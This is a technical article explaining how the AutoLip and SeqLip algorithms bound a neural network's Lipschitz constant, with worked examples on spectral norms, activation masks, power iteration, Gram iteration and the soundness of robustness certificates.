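# AutoLip and SeqLip: estimating a neural network's Lipschitz constant from layer norms and singular-vector alignment

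## The Lipschitz constant of a network and the matrices that determine it

The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can stretch the distance between two inputs. For a neural network, it measures how sensitive the output is to changes in the input. If the constant is 10, an input change of length 0.1 changes the output by at most 1. Researchers want to know this constant because trained classifiers often switch their answer after an input change too small for a person to notice, and an upper bound on the constant limits how easily that can happen.

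Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, introduced two algorithms for estimating the constant. AutoLip works on any function that software can differentiate automatically, and on a plain feedforward network it reduces to multiplying one number per layer. SeqLip works only on feedforward networks and is designed to give a lower estimate by measuring how closely the output direction that one layer stretches most aligns with the input direction that the next layer stretches most. Both need only the weight matrices and the range of slopes of the activation functions, not input data.

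For a function f from one Euclidean space to another, the Lipschitz constant L(f) is the smallest number L for which

‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L · ‖x − y‖ for every pair of inputs x and y,

where ‖·‖ is ordinary Euclidean length. The definition is global: it covers every pair of inputs, including pairs that look nothing like the data on which the network was trained.

### Why the number must not be too small

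A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score. Call the gap between the top score and the runner-up the margin. If the input moves by a distance of at most ε, the vector of scores moves by at most L(f)·ε. The difference between two entries of a vector can change by at most √2 times the distance the vector moves, so the margin shrinks by at most √2·L(f)·ε. The predicted class therefore cannot change while ε stays below

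margin / (√2 · L(f)).

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) gives the certified radius in this form for Euclidean distance. It points out that the radius guarantees a stable answer, not a correct one, so a network that is confidently wrong about an input gives the same wrong answer throughout the radius. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) uses a variant that bounds the difference between each pair of scores directly. This removes the √2, and the test becomes whether the margin between the two scores exceeds that pair's Lipschitz constant times ε.

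Nobody knows L(f) exactly for a network of useful size, since computing it is NP-hard even with a single hidden layer, so in practice the formula uses another number in its place. For a margin of 2 and a true constant of 10, the correct radius is 0.141. Using 100 instead gives 0.0141, which is a valid but weaker guarantee. Using 5 gives 0.283, and the certificate would wrongly exclude a change of class between 0.141 and 0.283, where the formula with the true constant no longer rules one out. A certificate therefore needs a certified upper bound, which is a number proved to be at least L(f), rather than an estimate that is usually close.

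Mistakes of the second kind have reached published work. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, showed that earlier certifiers were unsound in ways an attacker could exploit, and that many of them relied on power iteration, a numerical routine that does not guarantee an upper bound. LipSDP, a well-known method based on semidefinite programming, came with a theorem that its result was an upper bound. *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds* (2020) disproved this for the method's most accurate variant, using a small network that approximates a cosine. The network's true constant is about 1, but the theorem would allow an arbitrarily small value.

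### How a matrix stretches space

Between its activation functions a network does nothing but multiply by matrices and add constants, so the stretching starts with the matrices. Every real matrix M has a singular value decomposition

M = UΣVᵀ.

Here U and V are orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect space without changing lengths, and Σ is zero except for the singular values s_1 ≥ s_2 ≥ … ≥ 0 on its diagonal. Multiplying a vector by M therefore rotates or reflects it, stretches or shrinks it along each coordinate axis, and rotates or reflects it again. M maps the unit sphere to an ellipsoid (a flat one if some singular values are zero), and the singular values are the lengths of its half-axes.

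The first column of V, written v, is the leading right singular vector, the input direction that M stretches most. The first column of U, written u, is the leading left singular vector, the direction of Mv. The two satisfy Mv = s_1·u. The factor s_1, which is the length of the longest half-axis, is the spectral norm of M, written ‖M‖, and M stretches no vector by more than this factor. When s_1 > s_2, the pair u and v is unique except that both may flip sign together.

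A single layer x ↦ Mx + b has Lipschitz constant exactly ‖M‖, because the bias b cancels when one output is subtracted from another. For two matrices applied in sequence, the norms alone don't determine the constant. Suppose M_1 triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged, while M_2 triples the second and leaves the first unchanged. Each has spectral norm 3, so the product of the norms is 9, but M_2·M_1 triples every vector, so its Lipschitz constant is only 3. The constant is smaller than the product because the direction that M_1 stretches most comes out along the first axis, which M_2 doesn't stretch. SeqLip accounts for this kind of mismatch, though a real network also has activation functions between the two matrices, which complicates the estimate.

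### The Jacobian and its masks

A K-layer feedforward network alternates affine maps with activation functions:

f(x) = T_K ∘ ρ_(K−1) ∘ T_(K−1) ∘ … ∘ ρ_1 ∘ T_1 (x), with T_k(z) = M_k·z + b_k.

M_k is the weight matrix of layer k, b_k is its bias vector, and ρ_k applies a fixed scalar function to each coordinate. That function is usually ReLU, relu(t) = max(t, 0). No activation follows the last layer.

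The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix of partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs. It is the linear map that best approximates how f changes near x. Both algorithms rely on the theorem that L(f) equals the supremum of the Jacobian's spectral norm over all inputs. L(f) is at most this supremum because each short step along the straight line from y to x changes the output by at most the Jacobian's norm at that point times the length of the step. The total change in output is therefore at most the supremum times the distance from y to x. L(f) is also at least the supremum because, at any input, a tiny step along the Jacobian's leading right singular vector changes the output by very nearly the spectral norm times the length of the step, so L(f) cannot be smaller than that norm.

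By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a feedforward network is a product in which weight matrices alternate with diagonal ones:

M_K · diag(σ_(K−1)) · M_(K−1) · … · diag(σ_1) · M_1.

The vector σ_k, the activation mask of layer k, lists the slope of the activation function at each unit's input when the network processes x. With ReLU, each entry is 1 for a unit that is on and 0 for a unit that is off, so multiplying by diag(σ_k) sets some coordinates to 0 and keeps the rest. For smoother activations, the entries lie in between. Scaman and Virmaux assume slopes between 0 and 1, which covers most functions in common use, though some have a maximum slope below 1. They list the sigmoid's Lipschitz constant as 1, which still gives a valid upper bound, but Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, prove that it is 1/4.

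In a ReLU network, the masks divide the input space into regions. Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024) explain in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem* that all inputs that switch the same units on and off share one Jacobian, and that the network is affine within each region. When the borders between regions have zero volume, L(f) is the largest Jacobian norm among the nonempty regions.

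At the borders, where some unit receives exactly zero, ReLU has a kink and no slope. By Rademacher's theorem, a Lipschitz function has a derivative almost everywhere, and Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, prove that the supremum is still correct if one skips any set of inputs with zero volume. Skipping the kinks is safer than including them, because the chain rule can give a wrong slope there. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, write the identity function as 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x). Its slope is 1 everywhere, but software that sets the slope of ReLU at zero to 0 computes a slope of 2 at x = 0. They also prove that the chain rule is reliable, even at the kinks, for all networks except those whose parameters lie in a set of measure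 zero.

### Letting the masks go free

The hard part of the Jacobian formula is the link between x and the masks. The masks of later layers depend on those of earlier ones, and all of them depend on a single input. Scaman and Virmaux cut the link. They let every entry of every mask take any value between 0 and 1, independently of the others, and ask for the largest norm the product can reach. Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, gave this quantity its name, the formal global Lipschitz constant:

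max over all masks σ_1, …, σ_(K−1) of ‖M_K · diag(σ_(K−1)) · … · diag(σ_1) · M_1‖.

The candidates include every mask that an input can produce, so the maximum is at least L(f). It can be larger because some candidates are masks that no input produces.

For ReLU networks, allowing fractional mask entries does not increase the maximum norm. Sbihi and colleagues show that the norm is a convex function of each entry when the others stay fixed, and a convex function on an interval takes its maximum at an endpoint. One can therefore move the entries to 0 or 1 one at a time without lowering the norm. This makes the search finite, but the number of patterns doubles with every hidden unit and reaches about 10³⁰ for a hundred units. Where the search is feasible, its result can be used to judge how tight more easily computed bounds are. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted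 Activations* (2024) does this by checking all patterns, including the impossible ones.

### The smallest example

These quantities can differ even in a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output. Suppose both hidden weights are 1, so M_1 is the column (1, 1), and the output weights are 1 and −1, so M_2 is the row (1, −1). Each matrix has spectral norm √2, so the product bound, which is the product of the spectral norms of all weight matrices, is 2.

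The leading left singular vector of M_1, (1, 1)/√2, is perpendicular to the leading right singular vector of M_2, (1, −1)/√2. Without an activation function between the layers, the network's matrix would be M_2·M_1 = 1 − 1 = 0, and its output would not depend on its input. A mask (σ_1, σ_2), where the subscripts here number the two units, changes the product to σ_1 − σ_2. With free masks, the largest absolute value of this difference is 1, which the network reaches when one unit is on and the other is off. The formal global Lipschitz constant is therefore 1, half the product bound.

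The true constant also depends on the biases, which have not entered the calculation so far. If both biases are zero, the network computes relu(x) − relu(x), which is zero for every x. The two units always switch together, so the only masks that occur are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and L(f) = 0. If the second unit instead has a bias of −1, the network computes relu(x) − relu(x−1), which is 0 up to x = 0, rises with slope 1 until x = 1, and stays at 1 from there on. Between 0 and 1 the first unit is on and the second is off, so the mask (1, 0) occurs and L(f) = 1. Sbihi and colleagues give a similar network, relu(x+1) − relu(x−1), whose constant is also 1.

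The constant function and the ramp have the same weights but different Lipschitz constants, because biases determine which masks occur. Neither AutoLip nor SeqLip uses biases when it bounds a feedforward network, so each method returns the same value for both functions. Ignoring biases causes error in only one direction. Dirksen and colleagues note that a ReLU network with biases never has a smaller Lipschitz constant than the same network with its biases set to zero. This is because the biases become negligible at large enough scales, and shrinking input and output by the same factor doesn't change the constant.

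Biases can raise the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network to the formal value but no higher. For any weights and any pattern of zeros and ones, one can choose biases that make the input x = 0 produce that pattern. The first-layer biases need only have the desired signs, the second-layer biases must also be large enough to outweigh the first layer's contribution, and so on up the network. The pattern then also holds in a small neighbourhood of zero, so L(f) is at least the corresponding norm. The formal global Lipschitz constant is therefore the best upper bound that can be certified from the weights alone, and any smaller guaranteed bound must use the biases.

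Murray found that leaving the biases out can also lead to false certificates when a network runs in floating-point arithmetic. Starting from a network that classifies handwritten digits, he added a bias of one million to every unit of the last hidden layer and a compensating bias at the output. The computed Lipschitz constants did not change, and the certifier that Tobler and colleagues had formally verified still certified 9,549 of 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. But the huge intermediate values magnified the rounding errors of 32-bit arithmetic, and for 24 of the certified images Murray found another image within the radius that the running network put in a different class. The upper bound is still correct for exact arithmetic, which AutoLip and SeqLip also assume.

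SeqLip does not search over all masks at once. It treats each pair of neighbouring layers as a separate problem and multiplies the results. When it solves every one of those problems to its true maximum (exact SeqLip), the quantities fall into a fixed order:

L(f) ≤ formal global Lipschitz constant ≤ exact SeqLip ≤ product bound.

For the two-unit network with zero biases, the four values are 0, 1, 1 and 2, and for the ramp they are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The first inequality holds because free masks include all the real ones. The other two follow from how SeqLip splits the network into pairs. Greedy SeqLip, the version for large networks, replaces the exact maximum with a local search, and its value has no guaranteed place in this order.

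## AutoLip: a bound computed through the network's operations

The product bound is several years older than AutoLip. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) described tiny image changes that make classifiers fail, and sought an explanation in how much each layer can stretch a change. They bounded each layer separately and multiplied the bounds. For a ReLU layer, the bound is the spectral norm of the weight matrix, because ReLU never moves two numbers farther apart: |relu(a) − relu(b)| ≤ |a − b|. They treated max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each window of an image, as never stretching distances, and used a Fourier formula for convolutions. Scaman and Virmaux know of no earlier upper bound on a neural network's Lipschitz constant.

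Multiplying layer norms works when the layers form a chain, but many networks also add the outputs of parallel branches or feed one result into several later steps. AutoLip extends the same reasoning to any function that a program computes from simple operations. The conference reviewers of the paper by Scaman and Virmaux were more impressed by other parts of the work. One called AutoLip a "trivial" generalization of multiplying spectral norms. Another pointed out that the experiments covered only sequential networks, where AutoLip adds nothing to the older product.

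### The algorithm

Deep learning libraries such as PyTorch record a computation as a graph whose nodes are simple operations. Number the nodes so that each one uses only results from earlier nodes. Node 0 holds the input, θ_0 = x, and node k computes

θ_k = g_k(θ_0, …, θ_(k−1)),

where g_k usually depends on just one or two of the earlier results. The last node, K, holds f(x). AutoLip attaches a number L_k to every node, as follows.

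1. Replace every branch that doesn't depend on x by its constant value.
2. Set L_0 = 1.
3. For k = 1, 2, …, K, compute L_k = Σ_i (max ‖∂_i g_k‖) · L_i, where the sum runs over the nodes i that feed node k.
4. Return L_K.

Here ∂_i g_k is the matrix of partial derivatives of g_k with respect to its i-th argument, and the maximum is over all possible values of the arguments. Scaman and Virmaux print the sum as starting at node 1, which would leave out the input, but their worked example needs node 0. The procedure makes one pass through the graph from input to output, the reverse of the direction backpropagation uses to compute a gradient.

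The first step keeps the bound for a linear layer finite. The software represents the layer Wx as a product of two nodes, W and x, and the product's partial derivative with respect to x is W. If W could be any matrix, the maximum norm of that derivative would be infinite. But W doesn't depend on x, so AutoLip fixes it at its trained value. The maximum is then ‖W‖, which is the layer's exact Lipschitz constant.

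In a feedforward network, each node has one predecessor that depends on the input, so every sum has a single term. The affine map T_k multiplies the running value by ‖M_k‖. The activation function's derivative is the diagonal matrix diag(σ_k), whose norm is its largest entry in absolute value, so an activation with slopes between 0 and 1 multiplies it by at most 1. AutoLip therefore returns the product bound ‖M_K‖ · … · ‖M_1‖.

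### Why the result is an upper bound

By the chain rule, the Jacobian of node k is a sum over the nodes that feed it:

Dθ_k = Σ_i ∂_i g_k · Dθ_i.

The norm of a sum is at most the sum of the norms, and the norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. So if each L_i bounds the norm of Dθ_i at every input, then Σ_i (max ‖∂_i g_k‖) · L_i bounds the norm of Dθ_k. The Jacobian of node 0 is the identity matrix, which has norm 1, so the bound holds there and, by induction, at every later node. At the last node, L_K is therefore at least the largest Jacobian norm, which is L(f).

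The bound doesn't depend on the chain rule, which can fail at the kinks of ReLU. For two inputs x and y, suppose we change the arguments of node k from their values at y to their values at x, one at a time. Changing argument i moves the node's output by at most max ‖∂_i g_k‖ times the distance between θ_i(x) and θ_i(y). That distance is at most L_i · ‖x − y‖, so the changes add up to at most L_k · ‖x − y‖. Luo and colleagues use this argument to prove a bound for networks with skip connections. They present the bound as new and describe Scaman and Virmaux's work as strictly sequential, but their proof uses AutoLip's recursion, with one constant for each module of the network.

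Multiplying out the sums turns AutoLip's final bound, L_K, into a sum over every path from input to output, where each path contributes the product of the constants along it. For example, a residual block x + φ(x) has two paths, so its bound is 1 plus the bound on φ. A stack of 50 such blocks has 2⁵⁰ paths, but AutoLip never lists them because each node stores the total for all paths that reach it.

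### A case where AutoLip is exact

Scaman and Virmaux illustrate the algorithm with the function

f(x) = ln(1 + e^(x/2)) + |x/2 − ω sin x|,

where ω is a constant, here taken to be positive. The table follows AutoLip through the graph.

| Node | Operation | AutoLip's value |
|---|---|---|
| θ_0 | the input x | 1 |
| θ_1 | θ_0 / 2 | 1/2 |
| θ_2 | the constant ω | fixed in advance |
| θ_3 | sin θ_0 | 1 |
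| θ_4 | θ_1 − θ_2·θ_3 | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_5 | absolute value of θ_4 | 1/2 + ω |
| θ_6 | ln(1 + e^θ_1) | 1/2 |
| θ_7 | θ_5 + θ_6 | 1 + ω |

Sine, absolute value and softplus, ln(1 + e^t), all have slopes of at most 1 in absolute value, so AutoLip carries its bound through them unchanged. The result, 1 + ω, is the true Lipschitz constant. For large positive x, the softplus term has a slope close to 1/2, and the expression inside the absolute value is positive, so the absolute-value term has slope 1/2 − ω cos x. At odd multiples of π the cosine is −1, so the total slope there approaches 1 + ω as x grows, without ever reaching it. AutoLip is exact here because every operation can come arbitrarily close to its largest slope at the same input, and all the contributions then have the same sign.

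### Cancellation and lost ranges

AutoLip overestimates the Lipschitz constant when contributions with opposite signs cancel. If node 1 computes −x and node 2 adds the result to x, the function is x − x, which is zero everywhere, so its Lipschitz constant is 0. AutoLip returns 1 + 1 = 2 because it uses the maximum size of each branch's slope but not its sign. For Jordan and Dimakis's version of the identity function, 2x − relu(x) + relu(−x), AutoLip returns 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, although the Lipschitz constant is 1.

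AutoLip also ignores which values a node can produce. Kuang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The multiplicative Lipschitz bound as an inductive bias*, give the example y = relu(1000x) followed by z = relu(−1000y). The product bound is 1,000,000, but y is never negative, so −1000y is never positive and z is always 0. They also prove that the bound is exact for short pieces of a network, such as a bias and an activation function followed by a weight matrix. Once a second weight matrix is added, the bound can become arbitrarily loose.

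AutoLip can return an infinite bound for a function whose Lipschitz constant is finite. The function sin x · sin x has slope sin 2x, so its constant is 1. At the multiplication node, the partial derivative with respect to one factor is the other factor. AutoLip allows that factor to be any real number, so the maximum is infinite. Restricting the factors to the sine's range, −1 to 1, would lower the bound to 2. For x · x the infinite result is correct, because the slope of x² is unbounded. Dot-product attention, a central operation in language models, also multiplies quantities that all depend on the input, and it has no global Lipschitz constant either.

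### The same function can get different bounds

AutoLip's result depends on the computation graph, so writing the same function differently can change the bound. Softplus had the value 1/2 above because the graph treated it as one operation. Splitting it into an exponential followed by ln(1 + t) makes AutoLip return infinity, because the exponential has unbounded slope.

AutoLip's bound also depends on how finely the network is divided into operations. Consider a network with one input, two hidden ReLU units and one output, with hidden weights 3 and 0.1 and output weights 0.1 and 3. If each layer is treated as one matrix operation, both have spectral norm √9.01, and the bound is their product, 9.01. If each hidden unit is a separate node, AutoLip adds up the two paths to get 3 · 0.1 + 0.1 · 3 = 0.6. This equals the formal global Lipschitz constant, which the network reaches when both units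 are on.

Smaller nodes don't always give a better bound. The function relu(x_1) + … + relu(x_100) has a true Lipschitz constant of 10. With matrices as nodes, AutoLip returns 10, since the identity matrix has norm 1 and a row of a hundred ones has norm 10. With one node per unit, it adds a hundred paths of value 1 and returns 100. A certified upper bound is valid however the function is written, so one can compute bounds for several versions and keep the smallest.

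AutoLip's bound is also loose when two outputs are joined into one longer vector. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018), which also builds network bounds from components, uses separate rules for different ways of combining functions. Composition multiplies the constants, addition adds them, and concatenation gives √(L_1² + L_2²), because the two parts occupy different coordinates. AutoLip's general rule gives L_1 + L_2 for any node with two inputs of slope 1, so for concatenated branches with constants 3 and 4 it gives 7 instead of 5.

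For ReLU networks, one can also lower the product bound by rescaling the weights without changing the function. Dividing a hidden unit's incoming weights and bias by a positive number and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the network's output unchanged. In the example with the weights 3 and 0.1, one can rescale both units so that all four weights equal √0.3. Each matrix then has norm √0.6, and the product falls from 9.01 to 0.6. Kuang and colleagues point out that rescaling can also make the product bound of any ReLU network arbitrarily large. On a small digit classifier, they searched for scaling factors that lower the bound, and it fell from 26.78 to 21.94 in 31 seconds. ECLipsE, a method based on semidefinite programming, took almost five minutes to reach 17.88.

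### Constants for activation functions

If the activation functions have Lipschitz constants other than 1, the product bound is also multiplied by those constants. Luo and colleagues list the values for common activation functions. The last column below raises each constant to the ninth power, which is the factor by which it multiplies the bound in a network with ten weight matrices and nine activations.

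| Activation function | Lipschitz constant | Effect of nine activations |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, tanh, softplus | 1 | 1 |
| Leaky ReLU, ELU (parameter at most 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Sigmoid | 1/4 | 1/262,144 |
| Swish | about 1.1 | about 2.4 |
| GELU | about 1.13 | about 3.0 |

The sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−t)), takes values s between 0 and 1, and its slope is s(1 − s). The slope is largest at s = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. Scaman and Virmaux use 1 instead, which makes the bound for a ten-layer sigmoid network 262,144 times larger than it would be with 1/4. Using 1/4 requires no extra computation. The correction doesn't affect the experiments in their paper, whose networks use ReLU.

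Swish and GELU, two smooth relatives of ReLU, have slopes above 1 for some inputs. Leaving their maximum slopes out of the product, as one may with ReLU, can therefore give a number smaller than the true Lipschitz constant. For example, a chain of nine single GELU units with weights equal to 1 has a product of weight norms of 1. With suitable biases, all nine units reach their steepest point at the same input, and the true constant is about 3.

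A similar mistake is possible with max-pooling, which has Lipschitz constant 1 only if its windows don't overlap. Scaman and Virmaux give it the constant 1, as Szegedy and colleagues did. With two windows that each cover two neighbouring entries, the input (0, 1, 0) gives the output (1, 1), because both windows contain the 1, while an input of zeros gives (0, 0). The inputs are a distance 1 apart, but the outputs are √2 apart. Tsuzuku and colleagues prove more generally that if an entry can belong to up to n windows, the constant is at most √n. AlexNet, an early image classifier, uses 3-by-3 windows placed two pixels apart, so a pixel can lie in four windows and each pooling layer needs a factor of 2.

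Batch normalization, which rescales each channel of a network's activations, is linear after training. Its Lipschitz constant is the largest of the scaling factors |γ_i| / √(v_i + ε), where γ_i is a trained parameter, v_i is the stored variance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Tsuzuku and colleagues recommend merging it with the preceding convolution and computing one norm for both. If the convolution acts as diag(3, 1) and the normalization as diag(1/3, 1), the separate norms multiply to 3, but the combined map is the identity, with norm 1.

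### The power method without a matrix

This assumes that the spectral norms are known. A singular value decomposition finds them to within rounding error, but its running time grows with the cube of the matrix size, and for convolutions even storing the matrix is a problem. A convolution with 3-by-3 kernels, 64 input channels and 64 output channels has 36,864 weights. On images of 56 by 56 pixels, it corresponds to a 200,704-by-200,704 matrix with about 40 billion entries, most of them zero.

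The power method avoids the full decomposition. It starts with a random vector v and repeatedly replaces v with MᵀMv, rescaled to length 1. Before rescaling, each step multiplies the component of v along M's i-th right singular vector by s_i². The component for the largest singular value grows relative to the others, so v turns towards the leading right singular vector and ‖Mv‖ approaches ‖M‖.

Scaman and Virmaux observed that automatic differentiation can supply the product MᵀMv. For an affine layer f(x) = Mx + b, define

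g(x) = ½ ‖f(x) − f(0)‖².

Subtracting f(0) = b removes the bias, so g(x) = ½ ‖Mx‖², and its gradient is MᵀMx. The program runs the layer on v, subtracts f(0), takes half the squared length of the result, and uses the library to compute the gradient. This requires neither building M nor writing code for its transpose. The same code works for a dense layer, a convolution with any padding or stride, or several linear layers in a row.

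Tsuzuku and colleagues published the same update and used it during training to keep the Lipschitz constant low. Because the weights change little from one training step to the next, they reuse the old vector and apply only one power step each time, which takes about as much computation as adding one image to the batch. They also found that in a batch normalization layer, v can end up with a single nonzero coordinate. Multiplying by a diagonal matrix can't make the other coordinates nonzero, so if another scaling factor later becomes the largest, the method keeps returning the old one. To prevent this, they add a little random noise to v at every step.

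### Stopping early gives a value that is too small

The power method estimates ‖M‖ by the length ‖Mv‖ for some vector v of length 1. Because ‖M‖ is the largest such length, this estimate is never too large in exact arithmetic, and it is too small unless v lies exactly along a direction that M stretches most.

Take M = diag(1, 0.99), whose norm is 1, and start with two equal components. Each step multiplies the second component by 0.99² relative to the first, so after 10 steps the ratio between them is 0.99²⁰, or about 0.818. The estimate is

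√((1 + 0.99² · 0.818²) / (1 + 0.818²)) ≈ 0.996.

AutoLip multiplies the layers' estimates, so an error of 0.4% in each one compounds. In a network of ten such layers with ReLU between them, the product is 0.996¹⁰ ≈ 0.961. The true Lipschitz constant is 1, since an input on the positive first axis passes through unchanged. The computed upper bound is therefore 4% too low, and a certified radius that uses it is 4% too large. Brau and colleagues classify this as a flaw in a certifier's design rather than a bug in its code.

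The power method converges more slowly on large matrices with many similar singular values. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (Delattre, Barthélemy and colleagues, 2023) compared the power method with its own alternative method on 100 random 2,000 by 1,000 matrices. The first two columns of numbers below are the paper's measurements. The last column gives the product of ten estimates that each have the measured error, as a fraction of the true product.

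| Method and number of steps | Average relative error | Time | Ten layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power method, 10 | −3.3% | 1.1 ms | 0.717 |
| Power method, 100 | −0.14% | 10 ms | 0.986 |
| Power method, 1,000 | −0.0002% | 104 ms | 0.99998 |
| Gram iteration, 10 | +0.0007% | 1.8 ms | 1.00007 |
| Gram iteration, 12 | +0.0000000004% | 2.1 ms | 1.00000 |

Some random starts needed up to 5,000 power steps before the error fell within numerical precision. The problem remains even when the power method is used inside a formula that is a proper upper bound. An earlier technique bounds the norm of a convolution by the norms of four smaller matrices, which it computes by the power method. On one layer of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, it returned 2.03, below Delattre and colleagues' reference value of 2.05.

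Tsuzuku and colleagues correct the estimate upward by a margin of error derived from the difference between the last two power steps. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that the margin is large enough. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 independent starts reduces the chance of falling below the true norm to less than one in a trillion.

### Gram iteration

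Delattre and colleagues' alternative approaches the spectral norm from above. It begins with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared matrix entries. This equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, so it is never smaller than the largest singular value, which is the spectral norm. Alone, it is a crude bound, since a matrix with a hundred equal singular values has a Frobenius norm ten times its spectral norm.

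The method improves the bound by replacing G with GᵀG, which squares every singular value. Repeating this makes the largest singular value dominate the rest very quickly. After t squarings, one takes the Frobenius norm of the current matrix and undoes the squarings by taking its 2^t-th root. The result is

(Σ_i s_i^(2p))^(1/(2p)), with p = 2^t.

The sum contains s_1^(2p) and its other terms are nonnegative, so the result is at least s_1 after any number of squarings. For diag(1, 0.99), the Frobenius norm is 1.407. Five squarings give 1.0066, and ten give a value less than 10⁻¹² above 1. For ten such layers with five squarings each, the product of the estimates is 1.068, so the certificate is slightly weaker but still valid.

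Repeated squaring soon produces numbers too large or too small for the computer to represent. The program therefore divides the matrix by its Frobenius norm at each step, records the factors, and multiplies them back in at the end. Without that last step, the result would no longer be an upper bound.

Unlike the power method, Gram iteration needs the matrix itself. For convolutions, Delattre and colleagues avoid building the full matrix by using the Fourier transform. If the convolution wraps around at the edges of the image, so that the left edge borders on the right, the transform splits the matrix into one small block per pixel position. The spectral norm of the matrix is then the largest spectral norm among the blocks. The layer with 40 billion matrix entries becomes 3,136 blocks of size 64 by 64, which a graphics processor can handle in parallel.

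Most networks, however, surround the image with zeros instead of wrapping around. Delattre and colleagues treat the wrapped norm as a close approximation, but it can be lower than the zero-padded norm. In their table for ResNet18, one layer with 128 input and 128 output channels has a bound of 4.39 and a reference value of 4.41, although they write that their bound was above the reference for every layer. The reference came from applying the power method to the zero-padded layer. Since that method doesn't overshoot, the layer's norm must be at least about 4.41, so 4.39 is not an upper bound. For a 3-by-3 kernel, computing the wrapped norm for an image with one extra row and one extra column does give an upper bound, because the zero-padded layer is then part of the larger wrapped matrix, and part of a matrix never has a larger norm than the whole.

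Rounding is the last source of error. Gram iteration gives an upper bound on the norm in exact arithmetic, but rounding at each step can leave the computed value slightly below the norm. Tobler and colleagues found a more serious failure in the code of an earlier certifier. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of its last layer. These changes cancel, so the network's Lipschitz constant stays essentially the same. But a bug that appeared only with small weights made the certifier compute tiny constants. It declared 98.42% of 10,000 test images both correctly classified and robust to changes of length up to 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found successful attacks within that distance for 8,682 of the images it had called robust.

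The same certifier had another flaw, caused by rounding alone. It computed Lipschitz constants of exactly 0 for networks with very small weights. The replacement uses Gram iteration and stores numbers as exact fractions, and a program verifier has checked the proof that its bounds are never too small. Computing with exact fractions is slow, but the bounds depend only on the weights, so the replacement computes them once and reuses them for every input.

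## SeqLip: choosing the worst activation mask between each pair of layers

Even with exact spectral norms, the product bound usually exceeds the true Lipschitz constant because it multiplies the layers' norms as if each layer received its input along the direction it stretches most. For each pair of neighbouring layers, SeqLip computes the most that the two matrices can stretch a vector under the worst activation mask between them, then multiplies the results. Every inner layer belongs to two pairs, so SeqLip divides that layer's stretching between the two.

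### When the product bound is exact

Write D_k for diag(σ_k), the mask that follows layer k, and suppose that every matrix has a single largest singular value. For ‖M_2·D_1·M_1‖ to equal ‖M_2‖·‖M_1‖, some input must be stretched by the full amount at both layers and lose nothing in between. That input has to lie along v_1, so it leaves the first layer along u_1. The mask must then turn u_1 into v_2 or −v_2. In a deeper network the same must happen at every activation layer:

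D_k·u_k = ±v_(k+1) for k = 1, …, K−1.

Scaman and Virmaux derive SeqLip from this condition, observing that a diagonal matrix has only a limited effect on a vector. When the activation's slopes lie between 0 and 1, the mask D_k multiplies each coordinate of u_k by a number in that range. The vector therefore keeps its length only if the mask leaves every nonzero coordinate unchanged, so that D_k·u_k = u_k. This means the product bound can be exact only if u_k and v_(k+1) are equal up to sign.

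A mask can partly correct a misalignment between u_k and v_(k+1). The component of D_k·u_k along v_(k+1) is a sum over hidden units, where each term is the product of the unit's mask entry and its entries in u_k and v_(k+1). The mask can keep, shrink or delete a term, but it can't change the term's sign or move length from one coordinate to another. In the two-unit network from the first section, the terms are 1/2 and −1/2, so the best mask deletes one of them and leaves an alignment of 1/2. If the leading vectors were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, both terms would be zero under any mask.

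### The derivation

SeqLip starts from the formal global Lipschitz constant, the maximum of ‖M_K · D_(K−1) · … · D_1 · M_1‖ over all masks. With four hidden layers of 20 ReLU units, searching over all masks jointly would mean comparing 2⁸⁰ patterns. SeqLip instead searches each activation layer separately, which here takes four searches over 2²⁰ patterns, or about a million each.

1. Write every weight matrix as its singular value decomposition, M_k = U_k·Σ_k·V_kᵀ. Each mask D_k now stands between V_(k+1)ᵀ on its left and U_k on its right.
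2. Drop U_K from the left end of the product and V_1ᵀ from the right end. They only rotate or reflect, so the norm stays the same.
3. Split the Σ of every inner layer into two equal parts, Σ_k = √Σ_k · √Σ_k, where √Σ_k has the square roots of the singular values on its diagonal. Leave Σ_1 and Σ_K whole.
4. Cut the product between the two square roots of each inner layer. This gives K−1 factors with one mask in each, and the norm of the whole is at most the product of the factors' norms.
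5. Maximize each factor over its own mask and multiply the maxima.

For three layers, the cut product is

(Σ_3 · V_3ᵀ · D_2 · U_2 · √Σ_2) · (√Σ_2 · V_2ᵀ · D_1 · U_1 · Σ_1).

In general, exact SeqLip is the product, for k = 1 to K−1, of

max over σ_k of ‖S_(k+1) · V_(k+1)ᵀ · D_k · U_k · S_k‖,

where S_k is Σ_k for the first and last layers and √Σ_k for the others. The mask in Scaman and Virmaux's printed formula has the index k+1, but it is the same mask, the one that follows layer k. If a weight matrix isn't square, one can use the compact form of the decomposition, which keeps only as many singular values as the smaller dimension. Then Σ_k is square and its square root is well defined.

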